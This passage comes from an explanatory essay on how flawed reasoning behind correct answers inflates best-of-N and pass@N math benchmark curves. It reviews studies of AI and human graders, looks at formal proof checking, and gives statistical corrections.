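|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One intermediate number changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing an intermediate number had no measurable effect on any judge in any of the five problem sets, regardless of the size of the change. Taşaltı and colleagues chose the original solutions by their final answers, so some may already have contained faults. This makes it hard to say what share of the unedited solutions a judge should accept, but it doesn't affect the comparison between versions of the same solution.

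### Would a person have accepted them too?

A human grader might well forgive one altered number. The lines after it still use the correct value, so it could look like a typing error, which graders may overlook under the rules of Wang and colleagues. Solutions to the competition problems are also typically 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, so the altered number may belong to an attempt that the model later dropped. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on the numbers they changed.

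The deleted ending is harder to excuse, but it isn't decisive. The last quarter of a long chain of thought may just re-check an answer already derived, so the remaining text may still contain a complete argument.

The copies with a wrong answer throughout are better evidence, because no reasonable grader would forgive an error that produces a wrong answer. Qwen3.6 accepted 54% of them, and R1-distill accepted 62%. Qwen3.6 and V4-Flash also accepted them more often than the copies with intact reasoning and only a wrong final answer, which a judge that forgave slips but checked the mathematics would not do.

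Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between the reasoning and the final answer dominates the verdicts of the two larger judges, but their figures seem to support a weaker claim. A wrong final answer lowered V4-Flash's acceptance rate by 75 points, and changing the reasoning to agree with it restored only 7. For Qwen3.6, the drop was 64 points, and agreement restored 20. Since most of the drop remained for both, the judges may have solved the problem themselves and compared answers, or noticed calculations that the change had broken.

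If AI judges mostly compare answers, they repeat the answer checker's work and would catch very few false positives, however well they identified wrong answers.

The original judge, R1-distill, is also inconsistent. Its verdicts disagreed on 22% of the unedited solutions for which it gave three, compared with 7% for V4-Flash and 2% for Qwen3.6. Requiring all three verdicts to be positive doesn't solve this. R1-distill then accepted only 36% of the unedited solutions, partly because many of its judgments ended without a verdict, and it still missed the altered numbers.

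### Why the judge now changes so little

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how far pass@64 falls when a solution needs the judge's approval. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, it fell by an average of 19.7 points for older policy models (from the Qwen2.5 family) but only 4.1 for newer ones (Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4). They argue that the measure now nearly matches ordinary pass@N because the judge approves nearly any solution with the right answer.

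That inference needs some care, since newer models may reason better. The same judge approved 61.6% of the older models' right-answer solutions and 94.8% of the newer models'. A judge that approved everything with a right answer could not produce that difference, so something about the solutions must have changed.

One change is that the newer models produce more right answers per problem. In the study, about 7% of the older models' samples had the right answer, compared with 38% of the newer models'. A problem with dozens of right answers needs only one approval, so it is almost certain to count as solved even if the judge rejects many of them. This explains only part of the difference between the two groups, because a difference remained when Taşaltı and colleagues compared problems with the same number of right answers.

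The newer models' reasoning could be sounder, or its faults could be harder to see. The second explanation is possible, since Qwen3.6 missed altered numbers planted in this kind of solution. It remains unconfirmed because nobody planted errors in the older models' solutions or graded either group by hand.

Three other judges, including R1-distill, gave nearly the same average difference for the older models, between 19.9 and 21.5 points. This agreement doesn't prove that the judges are accurate, because judges that make the same mistakes would also agree.

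Some of the remaining difference comes from the judge's token limit rather than from reasoning. A judge that runs out of tokens gives no verdict, and the solution can lose its approval as a result. When Gemma 4 judged the Qwen3.5 solutions, between 33% and 54% of its judgments reached the limit. Its judgments gave a difference of 5.7 points for those solutions when the policy models reasoned at length, and counting the unfinished judgments as approvals would remove 93% of that difference. Raising the limit would use more compute, and three judgments of one right-answer solution already took between 10,000 and 24,000 tokens.

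### Right answers with invalid reasoning

The planted errors in the audit were small and mostly numerical. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, planted flaws in the argument itself and left the final answer valid. They took solutions mostly from GSM8K and MATH and either removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, or replaced the argument with circular reasoning. They also deleted premises from some problems, so the solution relied on information no longer in the problem. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws, using instructions that included graded examples.

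All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, and they were at least 97% accurate on solutions where both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. They did much worse when only the reasoning was wrong. OpenAI's o1 gave less than full marks to 25% of those solutions, and GPT-5 to 52%. Even the best judge, Claude Fable 5, marked down only 83%. Every model had difficulty detecting missing steps, which matters here because Wang and colleagues count jumps in reasoning as one of four kinds of false positive.

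Some of these verdicts depend on how strict the grader is. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks because 20 and its double make 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it doesn't contain. Sun and colleagues count this as an error by the judge, but the solution does state the condition that determines the answer, and a lenient teacher might accept it.

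Sun and colleagues traced the judges' failures partly to the solutions' correct final answers. The judges often began by solving the problem, then either overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it. In a test of four open models, they took flawed solutions that the judge had passed and added one to the final answer, leaving the steps unchanged. The verdict changed in 50% to 87% of cases. This confirms that the correct answer had kept the judges from rejecting the bad reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because a solution with a wrong answer should fail whatever its steps.

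*Cliff* (2026) reports that a strong AI judge closely agrees with human experts on where the first mistake occurs in solutions with wrong answers. This is weak evidence of how well the judge would detect false positives, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. When the answer is known to be wrong, it is already clear that the solution contains a mistake.

People made errors on the flawed solutions too. In a study by Sun and colleagues, 195 American adults with at least a secondary education correctly judged 74.5% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems, and were close to chance when a step was missing. Replacing an AI judge with untrained readers would therefore not help much, so the relevant comparison is with expert graders.

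### How closely experts agree

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges a reference solution and a marking scheme and had them mark 224 handwritten exam answers by high-school students. A second human marker re-marked 50 of the answers, gave exactly the same score as the first 82% of the time, and never differed by two or more points. The best AI judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the human score on 38% of the answers and was at least two points off on 26%.

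Gemini 3 Pro matched the human score on 68% of 224 solutions written by language models, compared with 38% of students' answers to the same problems. The model-written solutions are closer to the best-of-N case, although Mao and colleagues didn't measure how well two human graders agree on them. Gemini's leniency about logical gaps is more worrying for counting false positives. In 20 of the 64 student answers where its score was at least two points off, the human marker penalised a gap in rigour and Gemini was too lenient.

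Olympiad proofs are harder to mark, even for people. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and had two experts mark the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

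| What the graders marked | Measure | Two people | Best AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exam answers (Mao and colleagues) | Same score | 82% | 38% |
| Model-written exam answers (Mao and colleagues) | Same score | not measured | 68% |
| Olympiad proofs, with marking scheme (Ospanov and colleagues) | Weighted kappa | 0.76 | below 0.70 |
| Olympiad proofs, without it (Ospanov and colleagues) | Weighted kappa | not measured | 0.53 |

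The gap between 0.76 and the best judges is uncertain because it is based on only 48 proofs from six problems. The fall to 0.53 when the judge has no reference solution or marking scheme is larger, and may matter more in practice because many benchmarks supply only an answer key. Ospanov and colleagues narrowed the gap for some models by having the judge argue for each possible mark and then compare the arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. However, the method needs a marking scheme, so it wouldn't work with an answer key alone.

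Both of these tests require more than best-of-N grading does, since counting false positives takes only a pass or a fail for each answer. On that simpler task, the judges of the Open Proof Corpus agreed about 90% of the time. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive open models matched leading ones on pass/fail agreement, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote made their approvals more trustworthy but missed more good proofs than a majority vote did.

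### Errors that don't cancel out

The evidence suggests that an AI judge doesn't overestimate every model's manual accuracy by the same amount, so its scores may be unreliable even for comparing models. On a set of graph-theory proofs in *GTBench* (2026), GPT-4o passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs and human experts passed 81%. For Mistral Large 3, GPT-4o passed 27% and the experts only 12%. Using GPT-4o as the judge therefore reduced the gap between the two models from 69 percentage points to 55. If the same thing happened in best-of-N, the judge would overrate small models with many samples, which scaling studies most often compare with large ones.

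Changing the judge can also change the result. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three AI judges checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts, such as finding a root numerically when the problem was meant to test analysis. The Gemini and Claude judges each flagged about 26% of the solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Ospanov and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked proofs 0.7 points too low out of 7 on average, while Kimi-K2.5 marked them 2.2 points too high.

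Judges can also be too strict. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, the same study of science problems, a checker that looked for faulty steps flagged 53% of the solutions that used no shortcut, because of local slips. The study was looking for a different fault, so this figure doesn't measure how often the checker was wrong about the steps. But a grader applying Wang and colleagues' rules would excuse at least some of those slips, so a false positive rate based on that checker would be too high. Telling a judge to be stricter may therefore make it miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms.

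### Letting a proof checker decide

A proof checker such as Lean avoids these problems because it rejects any formal proof with an invalid step, even if the argument is plausible or the final answer is right.

The formal statement still has to match the original problem. Take the earlier problem about a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1, where the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| is 17. A faithful formal version makes two claims:

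$$\text{some allowed quadratic has } |a|+|b|+|c| = 17, \qquad \text{every allowed quadratic has } |a|+|b|+|c| \le 17.$$

The model's flawed solution proved only the first claim. If whoever translated the problem into Lean left out the second claim, Lean would accept a formal version of the same incomplete argument, because every step would be valid for the weaker theorem.

Before Lean can check a solution written in ordinary language, a person or program must also translate it into a formal proof. A capable translator may fill in the missing half of the proof without being asked, so that Lean accepts an argument the policy model never made, while a poor one may fail to translate a sound solution. In the marble problem, a formal proof could list every possible pair and count seven kinds, which would confirm the answer without checking sample 4's faulty reasoning.

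The cleaner option is to have the policy model write the formal proof itself, as Brown and colleagues did in their Lean experiment. Best-of-N then needs no judge, because the proof checker can examine all N proofs. But this measures the ability to write formal proofs, which is a different skill from writing a solution that a person can follow.

Most final-answer benchmarks have no formal version. Wang and colleagues mention MiniF2F and ProofNet as collections that do, and describe translating informal problems as a significant challenge. AI systems have since become much better at writing formal proofs, so translation is probably getting easier too. People would still need to check that each formal statement matches the original problem, but only once per problem. For the 90 AIME problems, they would check 90 statements, however many models and values of N a study compares.

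## What do these errors do to a published scaling curve?

False positives make a published curve too high and probably too steep. The error in the slope depends on how the false positive rate, φ, changes with N. Comparisons between models are even more sensitive to these errors, because a lead of a few problems can disappear if the leading model has slightly more false positives.

### Too high or too steep

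Suppose automatic accuracy rises from 30% at N = 1 to 60% at N = 256, and φ is 20% at N = 1. Manual accuracy is then 24% at N = 1, and its value at N = 256 depends on φ at that N.

| | φ at N = 1 | φ at N = 256 | Manual accuracy | Manual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap stays at 6 points | 20% | 10% | 24% → 54% | 30 points |
| The rate stays at 20% | 20% | 20% | 24% → 48% | 24 points |
| The rate rises | 20% | 35% | 24% → 39% | 15 points |

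In the first case the published curve is 6 points too high everywhere, but the gain from sampling is correct. In the second case a fifth of the gain is spurious, though sampling still doubles accuracy. In the third case half of the gain is spurious.

Let A₁ and A₂ be the automatic accuracies at the two values of N, and φ₁ and φ₂ the false positive rates. The share of the automatic gain that consists of flawed solutions is

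$$\psi = \frac{A_2\varphi_2 - A_1\varphi_1}{A_2 - A_1},$$

and the manual gain is (A₂ − A₁)(1 − ψ). In the three cases ψ is 0%, 20% and 50%. A published gain is therefore right only if the extra samples add no flawed solutions on balance.

### Which case the evidence supports

The persistent gap that Wang and colleagues found is consistent with all three cases. An earlier version of their study also suggested that extra computation may help mathematics less than people first expected. The published version omits that passage. The suggestion is plausible, but it holds only if ψ is above zero, and a gap can persist even when ψ is not.

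The expert check by Rao and colleagues, which grouped problems by the number of attempts a model needed, measured something close to ψ. Problems that took three or four attempts account for a pass@N curve's gain between N = 2 and N = 4, and those that took five to eight account for its gain between N = 4 and N = 8. The experts found flaws in 35% of accepted solutions in the first group and 49% in the second. At these rates, about a third of the first gain and half of the second would be spurious. The experts read 100 solutions per group, so the 49% could be as low as about 39% or as high as 59%. They also read randomly chosen accepted solutions, and a good reward model might have picked sounder ones.

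For larger N, *Curing “Miracle Steps” in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* reports that the gap between ordinary and verified pass@N kept widening as N grew, although an AI judge did the verifying. In computer code, the false positive rate also rises with the number of attempts. The evidence therefore favours the third case for pass@N. Best-of-N probably behaves similarly. Wang and colleagues hand-graded it at several values of N, but they published those results only as charts and report a persistent gap without saying whether φ rose or fell.

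It would be unwise to extrapolate from N = 8 to N = 256. Rao and colleagues derive a formula for problems that first yield an accepted solution on attempt N. If every unsound solution has the same chance ε of passing the checker, and the problem's pass rate is estimated as 1/N, the chance that the accepted solution is flawed is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(N-1)}{1-\varepsilon},$$

up to a maximum of 100%. With ε = 1%, this gives 7% at N = 8, 49% at N = 50 and 100% from N = 100 onwards. But the formula predicts at least a fourfold rise between the second attempt and the fifth, while the experts' figures did not even double (from 28% to 49%) between the easiest group and the hardest. The chance of passing the checker with bad reasoning presumably varies a lot between problems, so the formula shows why the rate should rise but not how fast.

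### When hand grading changes the order

Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero on their 90 AIME problems, using best-of-256. The Oat-Zero model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

| Model | Right answers | Flawed | Sound | Automatic accuracy | Manual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero | 27 | 7 | 20 | 30.0% | 22.2% |
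| Instruct | 25 | 4 | 21 | 27.8% | 23.3% |

Oat-Zero is ahead by two problems under automatic grading but behind by one under manual grading. Wang and colleagues suggest that its training caused this reversal, because the reward did not depend on the intermediate steps.

That may be so, but these numbers are far too small to show it. The 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small counts, run from about 13% to 45% for Oat-Zero's false positive rate and from 6% to 35% for Instruct's. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about half the time. If a more lenient reader accepted two more of Oat-Zero's solutions, Oat-Zero would lead again. Its lead under automatic checking, two problems out of 90, is no more secure, so the comparison shows that the order can change but not which model is better.

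Hand grading can also widen a lead. *Curing “Miracle Steps”* tested four leading 2025 models on 32 problems chosen to provoke false positives. A small model had reached the right answer to each problem at least once in 32 attempts, but always through flawed reasoning.

| Model | Right answers | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 15 |
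| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 13 |

The models' ranking stays the same, but the gap between first and last grows from 4 problems to 12. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks, because the problems were chosen to be tricky. But they suggest that models with nearly equal automatic scores can differ greatly in how often their reasoning is sound.

### A small model against one 405 times its size

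The comparisons that matter most for scaling curves set a small model with many samples against a large model with one. Snell and colleagues based a claim on such a comparison in 2024, with a large model 14 times the size of the small one. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 when they chose the reward model and the sampling or search method to suit each policy model and task. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems.

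| Model | MATH-500 (of 500) | AIME 2024 (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B, one answer | 357 | 7 |
| Llama 1B, N = 512 | 361 | 3 |
| Llama 3B, with search | 378 | 9 |

The 1B model beats the 405B model by four problems on MATH-500 and loses to it on AIME. The MATH-500 lead would disappear if the 1B model had four more flawed solutions than the 405B model. Some of the 1B model's solutions had no boxed answer, so Liu and colleagues used another language model to extract its answers. If the 405B model's answers were checked with the usual rules, the checker's false rejections alone could account for the four problems.

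The 1B model may have the higher false positive rate. With a single answer it solves only 130 of the 500 problems, so the search supplies a net 231 of its 361 right answers, presumably on problems it finds harder. Suppose the solutions are flawed for 10% of the first 130 right answers, 20% of the other 231, and 10% of the 405B model's 357. Then the 1B model has about 302 sound solutions and the 405B model about 321. These rates are invented, and the true ones could favour the 1B model, particularly if the reward model was good at finding errors.

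More samples might never close such a gap, as Stroebl and colleagues found for computer code. If the 405B model's manual accuracy is 64%, a small model whose φ stays above 36% can't match it at any N.

To test the 1B claim on these 500 problems, people would have to read the 718 solutions with right answers (361 from one model and 357 from the other) without knowing which model wrote each one. At least some solutions should have two graders, and the models should be compared problem by problem because both answered the same ones. Testing the 3B model as well would add 378 solutions. The 3B model's lead of 21 problems is much more likely to hold up.

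Generalising beyond MATH-500 is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 15%, we would need about 680 accepted solutions from each model, assuming independent samples, and neither Llama model has that many here. On AIME 2024, the 3B model leads by nine problems to seven, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, and reading the solutions carefully would not make up for such a small sample.

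### How to correct a curve

Reading every solution behind a curve is rarely affordable, but reading a random sample of the accepted ones at several values of N is. If the checker accepts K solutions at some N, and readers find that a share $\hat\varphi$ of a random n of them are flawed, the corrected accuracy and its standard error are

$$\hat M = A(1-\hat\varphi), \qquad \text{SE}(\hat M) = A\sqrt{\frac{\hat\varphi(1-\hat\varphi)}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right)}.$$

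The last factor shrinks the standard error as the readers read more of the K solutions, and makes it zero once they have read them all. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the readers find only a few flawed solutions, a Wilson interval is safer.

Here is an invented example with 500 problems, in which readers grade 100 accepted solutions at each of three values of N.

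| N | Accepted | Automatic accuracy | Flawed, of 100 read | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 50% | 10 | 45.0% ± 2.3 |
| 16 | 325 | 65% | 16 | 54.6% ± 3.9 |
| 256 | 375 | 75% | 24 | 57.0% ± 5.4 |

The published gain from N = 1 to N = 256 is 25 points. The corrected gain is 12 points, with an interval from about 6 to 18 if the readers drew the samples separately. So 300 readings are enough to show that the published gain is too large, but not whether going from 16 samples to 256 helped at all, because the corrected gain there is 2.4 points, give or take 6.6. A researcher interested in that part of the curve should do most of the readings there.

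These margins apply to the 500 problems in the benchmark. The margins are wider for claims about other problems of the same kind, because the benchmark is itself a sample. At N = 256, the margin grows from 5.4 points to about 6.9.

Rao and colleagues' expert check is a good model for the reading. Three mathematicians with doctorates graded 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from. This matters because a reader who expects more errors at high N may look harder for them. But only one person read each solution, so we can't tell from the study how much the rates depend on the reader. A second reader for a quarter of the sample would help a lot, and the same rules must apply at every N.

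People should do the grading, because AI judges tend to judge a solution by its final answer, as Taşaltı and colleagues found. Rao and colleagues also tried two AI judges on larger samples from the same groups. In the hardest group, where people rejected 49% of the solutions the checker had accepted, the judges rejected 24% and 13%. A correction based on the first judge would leave a good part of the inflated gain in place, and one based on the second would leave most of it. Readers should also look at some of the solutions the checker rejected, because the formula ignores any that were sound.

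Averaging across problems can also make the correction wrong. Wen and colleagues calculate the share of right answers with correct reasoning, 1 − φ, for each problem and then average over problems. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in 90 of 100 samples, always with correct reasoning, and a hard one right in 10 of 100, with correct reasoning only once. Single-sample accuracy is 50%, and the average of the two shares (100% and 10%) is 55%. Multiplying 50% by 55% gives a manual accuracy of 27.5%, but the true figure is 91 out of 200, or 45.5%. The correction needs the share among all accepted solutions, pooled across problems, which here is 91%.

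### Does flawed reasoning matter if the answer is right?

Someone could object that the curves need no such correction. An engineer evaluating an integral wants the right number, and automatic accuracy measures how often the model gives it. A bad derivation does no harm if nobody reads it. On this view, a method that guesses well is a good method, and hand grading holds the model to a standard its users never asked for.

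The objection is correct for that engineer, and it applies to much real use. It fails most clearly when the user needs the reasoning itself, as in a proof, which has no separate answer to get right. A student who copies the cube-root solution incorrectly learns that ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 is about 3.3, and will get the next term of the continued fraction wrong.

A benchmark score predicts how often the model will be right on new problems without an answer key only if the model's flawed methods work as well there as on the benchmark. A remembered answer doesn't help with a new problem, and the coincidence in the marble problem disappears if Tom has one fewer yellow marble. A good guess based on symmetry, however, might work just as well on new problems. Measuring automatic accuracy on problems written after the model's release can settle this part of the dispute without anyone reading the model's reasoning.

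Even with fresh problems, a user without an answer key has to decide whether to trust a particular answer, often with only the solution as evidence. A careful reader who finds flawed reasoning will reject the answer even if it happens to be right. Someone who reads carelessly and misses the flaws will trust wrong answers as much as right ones.

The last case is training data. Developers often sample many solutions, keep the ones with right answers, and train the next model on them. Wang and colleagues argue that false positives in this data teach a model answers instead of methods. If so, flawed reasoning behind right answers now will lead to wrong answers later, so it should concern even someone who only wants right answers.

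The evidence for this is suggestive. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer accepted solutions to rejected ones. Drawing 16 samples per problem instead of 2 tripled the number of training pairs, from 5,246 to 16,241, but the trained model's average over five benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. Both averages beat the untrained model's 17.9%, so training on data with false positives still helped. They attribute the decline to lucky guesses, but also argue that rarely sampled solutions pull the model too far from its usual behaviour, which would do harm even if every solution were sound. The one-point drop is also only about twice the variation between training runs.

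*Curing “Miracle Steps”* reports a larger effect in the same direction from its rubric experiment. The model rewarded for its reasoning beat the one rewarded for final answers on all four benchmarks and at every N, even when only the final answer counted. Some of that advantage may come from mathematical knowledge that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on through the rubrics. The study did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics, which would have helped separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of rewarding reasoning.
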